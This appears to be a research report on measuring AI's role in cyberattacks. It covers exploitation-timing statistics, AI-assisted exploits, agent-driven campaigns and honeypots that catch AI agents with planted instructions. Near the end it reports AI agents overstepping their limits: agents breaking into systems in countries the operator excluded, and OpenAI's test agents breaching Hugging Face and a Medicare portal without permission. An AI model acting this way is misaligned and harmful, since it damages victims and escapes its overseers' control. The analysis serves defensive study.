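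Many AI-found flaws are also recent. CyberScoop points out that Project Glasswing began in April, and that Microsoft and OpenAI announced their own bug-hunting systems in May. A better test would follow AI-found flaws and other flaws for the same number of days after publication, say 90, and compare the share of each group that attackers had used by then.

An average over all flaws also hides large differences in danger. According to ITPro, Google rated about 3% of the flaws disclosed in 2026 as "high" risk, which would be roughly 1,800 by the end of August. Attackers exploited 75 of these (about 4%) and 66 of the other 59,000 or so (about 0.1%). Google may sometimes raise a rating after it learns of an attack, which would make the true difference smaller. Even so, a model that finds 10,000 minor flaws would probably have less effect on attacks than one that finds 300 serious ones.

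#### An attack on an AI-found flaw need not have used AI

Known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogues record which flaw an attacker used, but not how the attacker wrote the exploit. Once a flaw is public, an attacker can write an exploit without a model by reading the description, studying the patch or copying someone else's code. An attacker can also ask a model to write an exploit for a flaw that a person found years earlier.

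The 14 exploited flaws show that AI systems working for defenders have found at least 14 flaws that attackers considered worth using. They are not a count of AI-assisted attacks, and they don't set a minimum or maximum for that count. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google regards cases of attackers exploiting AI-found flaws as an early indicator and not yet an established trend.

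### Three histories after disclosure

#### BeyondTrust, CVE-2026-1731

The BeyondTrust flaw that Hacktron's AI agent found let an attacker run commands on the machine without logging in. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of public disclosure, and five more within seven days. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 13 February 2026.

This is much stronger evidence than a catalogue entry, because Google also saw what the attackers did next. Greig reports that they gained higher privileges, stole data, and installed malware and cryptocurrency miners, so at least some of the attempts succeeded. He doesn't mention the attackers using AI, and they may not have needed it, because a flaw that passes commands straight to the operating system is often easy to exploit once somebody has described it.

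The attacks also followed a discovery that Hacktron's agent made for defensive purposes. Without that discovery, attackers might have found the flaw later, or never. AI may therefore have contributed to these break-ins through the disclosure, even if no attacker used a model. In that case, a developer could search accurate logs for the people who attacked BeyondTrust customers and find nothing.

#### ActiveMQ, CVE-2026-34197

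Garrity reports that by May 2026 attackers had exploited the flaw that Naveen Sunkavally found with Claude, and CISA had listed it. The flaw counts as one of the 14, but Garrity doesn't give the date of the disclosure or the first attack, so readers can't calculate the time-to-exploit from his account.

ActiveMQ is open source, so an attacker could also have used Sunkavally's method. An attacker who found the flaw first would have had a zero-day. The catalogue entry shows only that somebody exploited the flaw.

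#### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Hundreds of broken proofs of concept followed PHP's two October fixes. Treating the first published code as the first exploit would have put the exploit too early, perhaps much too early, and made the time-to-exploit too short. Model-written code may make this error more common, because it is now easy to produce something that looks like an exploit.

Exploit code that doesn't work can also affect a KEV catalogue, because CISA counts failed attempts. If somebody runs a broken proof of concept against a honeypot, the honeypot's owner may log an attempt to exploit the flaw before any working exploit exists. The time to the first attempt then differs from the time to the first successful attack, and most published statistics don't separate the two.

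### Three measures of speed

Companies publish very different figures for how long attackers take to exploit a flaw. In 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reported an average of minus seven days, while the security companies VulnCheck and Rapid7 reported medians of 80 days and five days. These figures can all be right, because the companies measure the time between different events and include different flaws.

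| | Mandiant | VulnCheck | Rapid7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | Release of the patch | Publication of the CVE | Publication of the flaw |
| Clock stops | First known exploitation | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Entry in CISA's catalogue |
| Flaws included | Exploited flaws that Google tracks | All flaws newly added to VulnCheck's catalogue, of any age | Severity 7–10 out of 10, published in the year studied and later listed by CISA |
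| Earlier result | Mean of −1 day in 2024 | Median of 120 days in 2025 | Median of 8.5 days in 2024 |
| Latest result | Mean of −7 days in 2025 (estimate) | Median of 80 days in the first half of 2026 | Median of 5.0 days in 2025 |

#### Mandiant's mean

Zero-day attacks enter Mandiant's average as negative numbers. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, interprets the −7 as showing that "exploitation is routinely occurring before a patch is even released". This may be true, but a mean can't show it. Suppose that attackers first used five flaws at these times, in days after the patch:

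−60, 0, 3, 5, 10

The sum is −42, so the mean is −8.4 days. The median is 3 days, and attackers used only one of the five flaws before its patch existed. If an investigator later found that the earliest attack came 90 days before the patch instead of 60, the mean would drop to −14.4 days and the median would stay at 3.

The share of exploited flaws that were zero-days better supports Kutscher's statement. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that 97 of the 138 exploited flaws in Mandiant's sample of those disclosed in 2023, or 70%, were zero-days. Google's monthly averages imply a share of roughly 76% in 2025 and 62% in the first eight months of 2026. So attacks before the patch were routine among the exploited flaws that Google knows about, but their share was falling in 2026.

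The dates are often rough. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that reports often don't disclose a flaw's first exploitation, or give only the month or quarter. A date given only as "August" could be wrong by up to 30 days, which is five times the change between Mandiant's last two averages. Dates also change as investigations continue. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) reports that criminals sent extortion emails about a flaw in Oracle's business software in September 2025, and that Mandiant then found evidence that the exploitation had begun as early as August.

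The treatment of extreme cases matters even more. Mandiant's mean for 2023 was 5 days, but prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*, a second-hand account, says that Mandiant left out 15 flaws with unusually late attacks and that including them would have raised the mean to 47 days. Kutscher's announcement doesn't give the number of flaws behind the −7 or mention any exclusions. That figure is a useful sign that investigators keep finding long-running zero-day campaigns, but it is much less useful for estimating how quickly attackers exploit a typical flaw.

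#### VulnCheck's median

VulnCheck's median fell from 120 to 80 days, which looks like faster exploitation. Over the same period, the share of flaws with evidence of attack by the day of CVE publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%, which looks like slower exploitation. (CyberScoop calls the 120 and 80 days averages, but they are medians and shouldn't be set beside Mandiant's mean.)

The counts in VulnCheck's chart show how both changes can happen together. One unlabelled series in the chart covers 884 flaws and appears to be for 2025, because 29.0% of those flaws had evidence of attack by publication day.

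| Time from CVE publication to first evidence of attack | 2025 (apparently) | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication day | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
| 1–31 days | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
| 32–365 days | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
| 1–2 years | 92 (10.4%) | 56 (11.3%) |
| More than 2 years | 228 (25.8%) | 92 (18.6%) |

The share of flaws attacked by publication day fell, but the share first attacked long after publication fell more, so the median time to first attack became shorter.

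The apparent speed-up depends on those old flaws. Without flaws that were more than a year old, 564 remain for 2025 and 347 for 2026. The midpoint then falls within the 1–31 day group in both periods, but about a third of the way through it in 2025 and more than three quarters of the way through in 2026. The median among flaws attacked within a year therefore probably got longer. This doesn't show that attackers slowed down, since fewer zero-days in the catalogue would have the same effect. But the fall from 120 to 80 days is poor evidence that they sped up. Much of the fall comes from a drop in the number of very old flaws for which somebody reported an attack for the first time, and that number depends on what honeypot operators choose to look for.

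#### Rapid7's median

Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) avoids the problem of old flaws by including only those published in the year under study. Between 2024 and 2025, the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing by CISA fell from 8.5 to 5.0 days, and the mean fell from 61.0 to 28.5 days.

The restriction creates a different problem, because slow attacks on recent flaws may not have happened yet. Rapid7 published its report in March 2026. If it counted listings up to then, a flaw published in December 2024 had about 15 months to be listed, but one from December 2025 had only three. The later year would be missing more of its slow cases, which would lower its mean in particular. If Rapid7 instead stopped counting at the end of each calendar year, the two years would be comparable, but a flaw published in December would be counted only if it was listed within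 weeks.

The time until CISA lists a flaw also depends on how quickly people notice and report attacks, so a fall of 3.5 days could mean that attackers moved faster or that evidence reached CISA sooner.

Rapid7 also argues that attacks are getting faster using the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw. The number of flaws with a score of at least 0.7 and no known attack fell from 338 in 2024 to 65 in 2025, and Rapid7 concludes that attackers now use high-risk flaws almost as soon as they appear. But the number of exploited flaws in its data rose by only 75, from 71 to 146, which can't account for a fall of 273. Rapid7 reports that average EPSS scores dropped considerably across all severe flaws, so many flaws that would have scored at least 0.7 in 2024 may have scored lower in 2025.

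The longer trend in Rapid7's data needs similar caution. It shows exploited flaws rising from 7 in 2022 to 146 in 2025, but Mandiant knew of 138 from 2023 alone. Mandiant's sample isn't limited to severe flaws, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Rapid7's records of attacks were probably less complete in the early years.

### Can a flood of new CVEs shorten the median?

A surge in published flaws can shorten the median time to attack even if attackers' behavior doesn't change. Suppose a catalogue adds 210 flaws in a normal half-year. If attackers exploit 100 of them 10 days after publication and the other 110 after 400 days, the median is 400 days.

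Now the number of newly published flaws doubles, and attackers treat each flaw exactly as before. They attack 200 new flaws 10 days after publication. The slow group still has 110 flaws because those were published more than a year earlier, before the doubling. The catalogue adds 310 flaws, and the median drops from 400 days to 10. About a year later the slow group also doubles, and the median returns to 400 days.

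The example is extreme, since real attack times don't fall into two neat groups, but any measure that combines flaws of all ages will tend to show faster attacks while the rate of publication is growing. Mandiant's and Rapid7's figures are less affected, because a zero-day attack doesn't depend on how many flaws defenders publish and because Rapid7 includes only one year's flaws.

A surge in newly published flaws probably explains part of the drop in VulnCheck's median time to first attack. CVE publications rose 45% from the previous six months to the first half of 2026, while KEV additions rose only 10%. The number of flaws first attacked between 1 and 31 days after publication rose from an average of 40 per half-year in 2025 to 75, as one would expect if attackers had more new flaws to choose from. But a surge wouldn't reduce the number of attacks on flaws more than two years old, which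 fell from about 114 per half-year to 92. Changes in the reporting of old flaws probably explain another part of the shorter median.

### Is AI speeding up attacks on patched flaws?

Google thinks that n-days accounted for most of the growth in exploitation in 2026, and that AI may be helping. Its researchers, quoted by Greig, write that "it is possible" attackers find it easier to use models to compare software versions, read patches and disclosures, and turn published proofs of concept into working attacks. This is plausible, since Claude Mythos Preview turned some Firefox patches into working exploits and OpenAI's Linux experiment suggests that exploits are becoming cheaper.

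Google's counts partly support this. Between 2025 and 2026, the monthly average of exploited flaws rose from about 10.6 to 17.6, and that of zero-days rose from 8 to 11. Subtracting the zero-days leaves about 2.6 n-days a month in 2025 and 6.6 in 2026, about two and a half times as many. The number of CVEs published per month rose by about 80%, so n-day exploitation grew faster than the publication of new flaws.

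VulnCheck's data are weak evidence of the same trend. In 2025, attackers first used 80 flaws between 1 and 31 days after publication, equal to 0.17% of a year's worth of new CVEs. In 2026, they first used 75 in that window, equal to 0.21% of a half-year's worth. That is a 28% increase in the share, but the counts are so small that chance alone could account for it. Google's increase is also based on small numbers, because its rounded averages imply only about 30 n-days in all of 2025. The two companies will often have counted the same flaws, so their results don't independently confirm each other.

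Another VulnCheck count shows no acceleration. According to Garrity, attackers used roughly 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025, apparently over the same months. The count includes flaws that attackers used on or before publication day, so a fall in zero-days could hide a rise in fast n-day attacks. It does show that attackers' use of new flaws didn't keep pace with the sharp rise in the number published.

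#### Rival explanations

One alternative explanation is that attackers had more high-risk flaws to choose from. ITPro reports that disclosures of such flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. Help Net Security reports that attackers exploited 75 of them in eight months, compared with 28 in all of 2025. If attackers target the same proportion of high-risk flaws as before, the number exploited will rise with the number disclosed. AI may be partly responsible for the increase in disclosures, because it finds flaws for defenders, but this is different from helping attackers write exploits.

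Criminal markets have also changed. Rapid7 attributes faster attacks partly to AI, but it also points to initial access brokers, who break into companies and sell the access to others. A broker can exploit a new flaw at many companies within days and leave the theft or extortion to the buyers. This division of labour could make n-day attacks faster even without AI.

The trend is also older than capable AI. Mandiant's mean fell from 63 days in 2018 to 32 days in 2021–2022 and 5 days in 2023. That 58-day drop, out of a total of 70 days between 2018 and 2025, came long before a model could reliably turn a patch into an exploit. The mean is a poor measure of n-day speed, as the five invented flaws showed, but fast n-day attacks aren't new. In Mandiant's sample for 2023, attackers used 29% of n-days within a week of disclosure, according to prog.world. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard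 2025 as a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

More thorough detection could also explain some of the rise. An attack that nobody would have noticed in 2024 may enter a catalogue in 2026 because a company has added a canary for the targeted product.

Google's figures for zero-days are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the modest increase could mean either that models are not yet good enough to find important zero-days, or that attackers are finding many with AI and using them unnoticed. He thought the second less likely. Infosecurity Magazine reports a jump to 22 zero-days in August, which complicates his argument. Without August, the monthly average for 2026 would be about 9, barely above the 2025 level. But Google warns that a vendor's release schedule or a single campaign can easily change a monthly count,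 so the August figure could be the start of a rise or just chance.

#### Where an effect of AI should appear

Two flaws from 2023 suggest a more direct test. Attackers exploited a flaw in a payments plugin for WordPress soon after an exploit became available, because it was simple to exploit and they could automate the attack. They took much longer to exploit a flaw in Fortinet's FortiOS, even though it was widely reported and had public exploits from the start. Help Net Security explains that a working attack had to get past several protections in the device's memory. In that year's data, Mandiant found no consistent relationship between the release of a public exploit and the timing of attacks.

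If models are speeding up n-day attacks, the time to first attack should fall most for flaws that are difficult to exploit, like the one in FortiOS. Criminals could already exploit simple flaws within days, so AI can save them little time there. Better detection or more active access brokers should shorten the times for both kinds of flaw. None of the three companies separates its published figures by how hard the flaws are to exploit, although each could do so for flaws it has already dated.

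N-day exploitation probably did grow during 2026, and AI assistance is a reasonable guess at part of the cause, but the counts can't show how large a part. Even if a catalogue showed attackers exploiting flaws in two days instead of two months, it wouldn't show whether they were lone beginners using a model or well-staffed teams working without one.

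## Traces of AI found in real attacks

A catalogue entry can record when an attack happened without showing how the attacker carried it out. Incident responders, threat-intelligence teams and operators of decoy servers sometimes learn more, because they recover an exploit, an intruder's files or the machine that ran the attack. They rarely have the attacker's prompts, which Anthropic had for GTG-1002, so they have to infer whether a model took part from what the attacker left behind.

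It is sometimes easy to tell that an attack used AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (11 May 2026) describes PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program with a prompt written into its code. The program sent a description of the phone's screen to a Gemini model, which replied with the next tap or swipe. Anyone who reads the code can see that it uses a model, and which one. Most traces are more ambiguous, including those in the best-known case from the same report.

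### Google's zero-day of May 2026

Google found that several prominent cybercriminals were planning to attack many targets at once with a zero-day exploit. The exploit, a Python script, bypassed two-factor authentication (the second check after a password) in a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web browser. Google believes this was the first time it had identified a zero-day exploit that criminals developed with AI.

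The result of the plan is much less certain. Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker, says that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use, and reports no victims. The exploit worked only with a valid username and password, so the criminals would have needed stolen login details for every target. In the sequence of outcomes, this case reaches a working exploit but not a confirmed attack on a real target.

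Google doesn't believe the criminals used Gemini, but it has "high confidence" that they used some AI model to help find the flaw and build an exploit for it. The evidence it published supports one of these two claims much more strongly than the other.

| Sign | Evidence that AI wrote the script | Evidence that AI found the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Many explanatory comments, as in a tutorial | Fairly strong | Very weak |
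| An invented severity score | Strong | Very weak |
| Textbook layout, with detailed help menus and neatly coloured output | Moderate, since some programmers write this way | Very weak |
| A flaw in the program's logic | None | Some |

The severity score is the strongest sign of AI use in the code. The flaw was secret, so no published score existed, and a criminal has little reason to write one. A model trained on thousands of public advisories and demonstration exploits could easily add a score because those texts often include one.

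But a person could have found the flaw by hand and asked a model to write the script, which would have contained the same comments and invented score. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that AI found the flaws behind 500 of 1,000 exploits and wrote the scripts for all 500. People found the flaws behind the other 500 and had a model write half of those scripts. Suppose also that signs like Google's appear in 60% of model-written scripts and 2% of human-written ones.

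| | Exploits | With signs of AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI found the flaw and wrote the script | 500 | 300 |
| A person found the flaw, AI wrote the script | 250 | 150 |
| A person did both | 250 | 5 |

Of the 455 exploits with signs of AI, a model wrote 450 (99%). Seeing these signs in an exploit's code raises the chance that AI also found the flaw only from 50% to 66% (300 of 455).

Google's argument about how the flaw was found depends on the type of flaw. The developer had written an exception into the program that contradicted the program's own rule about two-factor authentication. Fuzzers, which feed a program unusual input until it crashes, aren't designed to find mistakes like this, because they don't cause a crash. Google argues that leading models are good at finding them, since they can compare what the code does with what its developer seems to have intended. The type of flaw is a good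 reason to think that a fuzzer didn't find it, but a weaker reason to think that a person didn't, because people also find logic errors by reading code.

Google may have evidence that it hasn't published. Judging by the published signs alone, AI almost certainly helped write the exploit and may well have helped find the flaw.

#### Removed signs and tidied code

The same example shows two errors that affect any count of AI-made exploits. The count can miss some of them, because an attacker can delete the comments or tell the model not to write any. It can also include human work, because someone who did all the difficult work by hand may use a model only to tidy the code. In the example, an analyst who took every sign of AI as proof of AI discovery would miss 200 of the 500 AI-found flaws and wrongly add 155 others.

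These errors nearly cancel out, so the analyst's total of 455 would look accurate, but it wouldn't stay accurate if attackers changed their habits. If they began cleaning up their scripts, so that only 10% of model-written ones kept the signs, the total would fall to 80 even though AI was finding just as many flaws. The total would rise if more people used a model to tidy their code, even if AI wasn't finding any more flaws.

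Attackers can also include AI-written code that their malware doesn't use. Google examined CANFAIL, malware that suspected Russian attackers used against Ukrainian organisations, and found comments that described whole blocks of the code as unused. Google thinks the attackers probably asked a model for harmless filler to hide the malicious part. The comments are strong evidence that a model wrote the filler, but they don't show how the attackers got into their victims' systems.

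### Exploits launched without a person

Attackers' own servers usually provide better evidence than a single script. In September 2026, Google said it had "not yet observed" fully autonomous attack pipelines in use against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Two months later, Google and Mandiant reported that attackers had automated both finding and exploiting flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time".

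Google's analysts found their evidence on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. A program on it called exploit_agent compared versions of popular web applications from before and after a security fix, identified the repaired flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it. The analysts also recovered data stolen from victims and scripts for guessing passwords and installing webshells, which are hidden back doors on web servers. Another script removed webshells that rival attackers had installed. Records of victims suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites, Help Net Security reports.

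The stolen data are good evidence that the operator got into some systems, but they don't establish that an exploit written by AI was used to get in. The operator could also have guessed passwords. The French websites indicate whom the operator was interested in, but not how many break-ins succeeded. The confirmed outcome is therefore theft by someone who had an automated exploit system, which is a weaker finding than theft by the system itself.

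Google seems to have inferred the system's autonomy mainly from its design. Kumari, in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, describes a framework that examined updates continuously and could launch an exploit once it found a weakness. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, it did so without waiting for anyone's approval. An analyst can check the program code to see whether the system stops to ask for permission, but the code is poor evidence of how often a person restarted the system, repaired it or threw away its mistakes.

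The configuration file also contains a comment in Russian that labels the AI model keys as being for an exploit_agent "pilot", so the operator may still have been testing the system. Another comment, quoted in NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, is an instruction to enter the keys in the file and not in the chat. That sounds like a coding assistant addressing its user, so a model may have helped to build the framework as well as run it, though a human colleague could have written the same words.

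#### Other exposed servers

In earlier research, Google found another open server that held instruction files for AI agents. Soon afterwards, the server began to display a dashboard with more than 23,800 stolen secrets, such as access keys for cloud and AI services. In a separate case from the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant investigated an attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of agents there. In under six hours, the attacker planned, built and ran a campaign that compromised thousands of login credentials belonging to third parties. Both cases provide a rare count of what the attackers obtained, but not of how many of the secrets they went on to use.

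Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat-intelligence team, followed an attacker who used a DeepSeek model to choose targets, obtain exploit tools and start attacks without human intervention. The first exploitation attempts failed. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) points out that Unit 42 could identify the model because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files. The attacker had also set up four other Chinese models, and had used Anthropic's Claude Code only to test connections.

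Investigators can sometimes recognise a scaffold from the traffic it produces. On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a free AI security-testing tool that attackers had been using since at least August. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports Google's view that such tools "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces in network traffic and code. These traces are more likely to reveal attackers who use well-known tools unmodified than those who build their own.

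### PaperCut, August 2026

The most detailed public record of results comes from GreyNoise, which runs a worldwide network of decoy systems to attract attackers. In late August and early September 2026, it tracked a campaign against PaperCut, print-management software used by schools and companies. The attacker, who was probably Russian-speaking, used hundreds of AI agents to break into at least 440 PaperCut systems. GreyNoise identified 395 of the affected organisations, in 48 countries.

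| Result | Systems | Share of 440 |
|---|---|---|
| Broken into | 440 | 100% |
| Login details collected | 280 | 64% |
| Operating-system or network secrets taken | 147 | 33% |
| Control of the organisation's whole Windows network | 12 | 3% |

A developer would find this far more useful than a statement that agents "attacked hundreds of organisations", because it shows how far each break-in went. It still doesn't give a success rate for the later stages. The attacker left many compromised systems alone for days, which GreyNoise says caused the delays, so the 3% reflects the attacker's choices as well as the agents' ability. When the agents did take over a whole network, it took them 5 to 144 minutes.

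The success rate for the first stage is also unknown. The attacker's tools collected 1,005 possible target addresses on the first afternoon, but the attacker revised the list several times before the main campaign. Dividing the 440 victims by 1,005 would therefore use the target count from an outdated list.

GreyNoise's timeline includes events that no victim could have logged, such as the attacker building a practice network in their own workspace. On 31 August the attacker started with an empty workspace and had control of a real victim's server just under four hours later. When the full campaign began the next morning, the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

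The 26 seconds that made headlines are weak evidence of AI ability, because an ordinary program can run a finished exploit against many servers at once. The four hours spent making the exploit are more informative, but they would be more useful if we knew how long the same attacker would have needed without a model. The attacker had PaperCut's security advisory and both versions of the software, and had searched the internet for published exploit code.

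PaperCut also issued emergency patches on 27 August because somebody was already exploiting the two flaws, according to SC Media. A catalogue of exploited flaws would therefore date the first attack to before the AI campaign, so the campaign's 440 compromised systems wouldn't change the number of exploited flaws or the time-to-exploit.

#### How much the agents did alone

The agents worked under a person's direction. About 80 minutes after creating the workspace, the attacker received a request for permission to continue. Clubic's *Assisté par des centaines d'agents IA* reports that the attacker still set the goals and limits and decided what to do with each victim. Later the agents did more without help, and GreyNoise once recorded them finding and fixing a bug automatically during the campaign.

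The agents also broke into systems that the attacker had meant to avoid. The attacker had listed 28 countries to leave alone, but GreyNoise's breakdown by country shows 20 compromised systems in eight of them, including nine in South Africa and five in Brazil. Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026) also mentions victims in Russia, which isn't in that breakdown. GreyNoise calls this "Agents Gone Wild" but says it doesn't know the cause. Location errors could explain at least some of it, because the attacker used a downloaded database to match internet addresses to countries, and such databases sometimes put an address in the wrong place.

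The main account is well supported. SC Media reports that the security company Blackpoint separately observed the same campaign. GreyNoise also identified both the agents' scaffold, OpenAI's Codex, and the model they used, which came from DeepSeek. An investigator who recognised only Codex could easily have blamed one of OpenAI's models.

### From single cases to a rate

In the PaperCut campaign, one attacker with AI agents broke into hundreds of organisations. The exploit_agent server shows that somebody built a system to exploit patched flaws without approval for each attack. These findings are valuable because a single well-documented case is enough to disprove a claim that such attacks never happen. But investigators can't tell from a case how often similar attacks happen unless they also know how many they missed.

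John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told SiliconANGLE (2026) in May that for every zero-day traced to AI "there are probably many more out there". This is plausible, since attackers can easily remove the signs that Google relied on. But the zero-day that Google traced to AI gives no basis for estimating how many others exist.

The exposed servers have a similar problem. Google's two servers and the files that Unit 42 examined all came to light because an attacker left something open. Three cases would imply about 15 such attackers if one in five makes that mistake, or about 300 if one in 100 does. Nobody knows the share, and attackers careless enough to expose a server may also be worse than average at hiding from their victims.

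For the same reason, Google's change of position between September and November doesn't show when the first autonomous attack happened. An attacker could have built a similar system in the spring and kept it hidden. Security companies also have a commercial reason to publicise a "first", so even a steady rise in published cases might partly reflect what they choose to investigate and announce.

### How decoy servers look for AI agents

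A decoy server comes closer to measuring a rate, because its operator can record every visitor, not just the notable ones. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes an early attempt by the research group Palisade Research. The group set up decoys that accepted remote logins over SSH, a standard way to control another computer, and spread them across ten internet addresses in several countries. It was hard to pick out the AI agents from the enormous number of ordinary scripts that try to log in to any such machine.

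For the first of two tests, they planted instructions for language models in the decoy's welcome message, some of its files and its replies to common commands. One instruction asked the model to enter a harmless command before continuing with its task. An agent might follow this instruction, but a script that can't interpret ordinary language wouldn't. Some follow-up requests, such as naming the first US president or writing a poem about the agent's purpose on the server, needed a little knowledge or imagination.

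A person could also follow the instruction, so the second test measured response time. In Palisade's own trials, agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o usually answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type.

| Visitor | Obeys the planted instruction | Answers within 1.7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Script | No | Usually |
| AI agent | Sometimes | Usually |
| Person | Sometimes | No |

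Neither test is enough alone, because scripts can respond as fast as agents and people can also follow the instructions. Palisade called visitors that passed the first test "potential" agents and those that passed both "confirmed" agents. One visitor obeyed the instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person, though it could have been a slow agent or someone copying text to and from a chatbot, whom neither category describes well.

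#### Palisade's counts

In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential AI agents. By early 2026, they had recorded over 21 million attempts and 14 potential agents, three of which were confirmed, according to Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026).

The rate in the first count was about one potential agent per million attempts, and in the attempts since then it was about one per two million. This apparent fall is weak evidence that attackers were using fewer agents. There were so few potential agents that chance could explain it. The rate is also per attempt rather than per attacker, so one script that tries thousands of passwords can lower it even if the number of agents stays the same.

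The tests may also have become less sensitive. Pasquini and colleagues note that developers increasingly train models to resist planted instructions. If only one agent in five obeyed these instructions, 14 potential agents would represent about 70 real ones. The time limit can also miss agents, because newer models may reason for longer before they answer. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that attackers could also deliberately slow their agents down to pass as people.

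The type of decoy also affects which attacks are recorded. Palisade's decoys imitated an ordinary SSH login, so they would probably have missed the PaperCut campaign's hundreds of agents, which were looking for print servers. Palisade's low count was reasonable evidence that autonomous agents made up a tiny part of the traffic to one common type of target up to early 2026, but it doesn't show that the same was true of print servers in August.

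#### Identifying the model

A visitor's own claim to be an AI system is weak evidence that it is one. In August 2026 GreyNoise found scanners that posed as web crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity while searching for passwords and access keys. The scanners used 824 internet addresses, none of which matched those the companies publish for their crawlers, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are posing as AI crawlers to hunt for exposed credentials* (2026).

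Pasquini and colleagues look for evidence that is harder to fake. Their decoys offer something an attacker wants, such as login details, but release it only after the visitor fills in a form that a real service might require. The form may ask for the name of the model and a short written explanation of a change to the system. The method accepts the model name if it is believable, and otherwise compares the wording of the explanation with samples from known models. An agent fills in the form to get what it came for, so the method doesn't depend on the agent obeying a planted instruction.

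The researchers tested the method on agents they ran themselves. It identified the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of cases, compared with about 7% for random guessing. Separate tests measured how the agent's scaffold (the software around the model) behaved, including how long it waited before giving up on a slow reply. These tests identified the right scaffold out of four in 92% of runs. When the researchers told six of the models to give a false name, the declared names became much less useful, but writing style still helped to identify the models.

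Results on real attackers could be much worse. The comparison of writing styles always picks the closest of the 15 known models, so it would give a wrong answer for any model that isn't among them. Accuracy of 90% can also produce many false accusations against a model that attackers rarely use. Suppose that one developer's model is behind 10 of every 1,000 agent attacks, and that the method's mistakes are spread evenly over the 14 wrong answers. It would correctly name that model in 9 attacks and wrongly name it in about

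990 × 0.10 / 14 ≈ 7

other attacks. Only 9 of the 16 attacks it attributed to the developer's model would really have involved it.

Agents may also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an AI hacking tool that identified common decoys in 97% of cases when its prompt listed the clues to look for, and in only 19% without the list. An attacker who added a few such lines to a prompt could avoid being recorded by a decoy, while a less careful attacker using the same model would still be counted.

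## Matching outside outcomes to developers' logs

Investigators who can name the model behind an attack still rarely know which customer used it, or how many others tried the same thing and failed. The developer's logs may show both, but someone first has to find the sessions that belong to the attack. Statisticians call this record linkage, which means deciding which entries in two separate collections describe the same event when they share no reference number. Medical researchers do it when they link hospital records to death certificates.

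Anthropic and Verizon couldn't link individual cases in their joint analysis because both companies had removed the details that identify accounts and victims. Two incidents from the summer of 2026 better show what a match requires.

### Two attacks by OpenAI's own agents

In both incidents, the attacker was an AI agent that OpenAI was training or testing, so the company had the logs and didn't need to search customers' conversations. OpenAI still took a week to connect one attack to its agents and almost eight weeks to notice the other.

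Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced the activity to a test of hacking ability but had no reason yet to connect it with Hugging Face.

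On 20 July they found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company. They contacted Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials in response to its own breach. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

The credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because anyone could have found them on the public internet. An unrelated attacker would be much less likely to have also used the same storage account and left traces of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face's investigation records made the match possible, and OpenAI could use them only because the two companies talked to each other.

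The second incident had no such record. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. The government's systems failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

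OpenAI carried out that review after the Hugging Face incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Hugging Face's disclosure therefore also helped uncover the Medicare breach, although it contained nothing about Medicare. The victim's own evidence came last, on 15 September, when staff at the responsible agency, Services Australia, confirmed that the flaw existed. OpenAI had emailed the agency five days earlier.

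### From a log entry to a known outcome

A developer first has to decide what counts as one attempt. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took 17,600 actions during the Hugging Face attack and that most of them failed. The success rate is therefore below 50% if each action counts as an attempt, but one out of one if the whole campaign counts as a single attempt.

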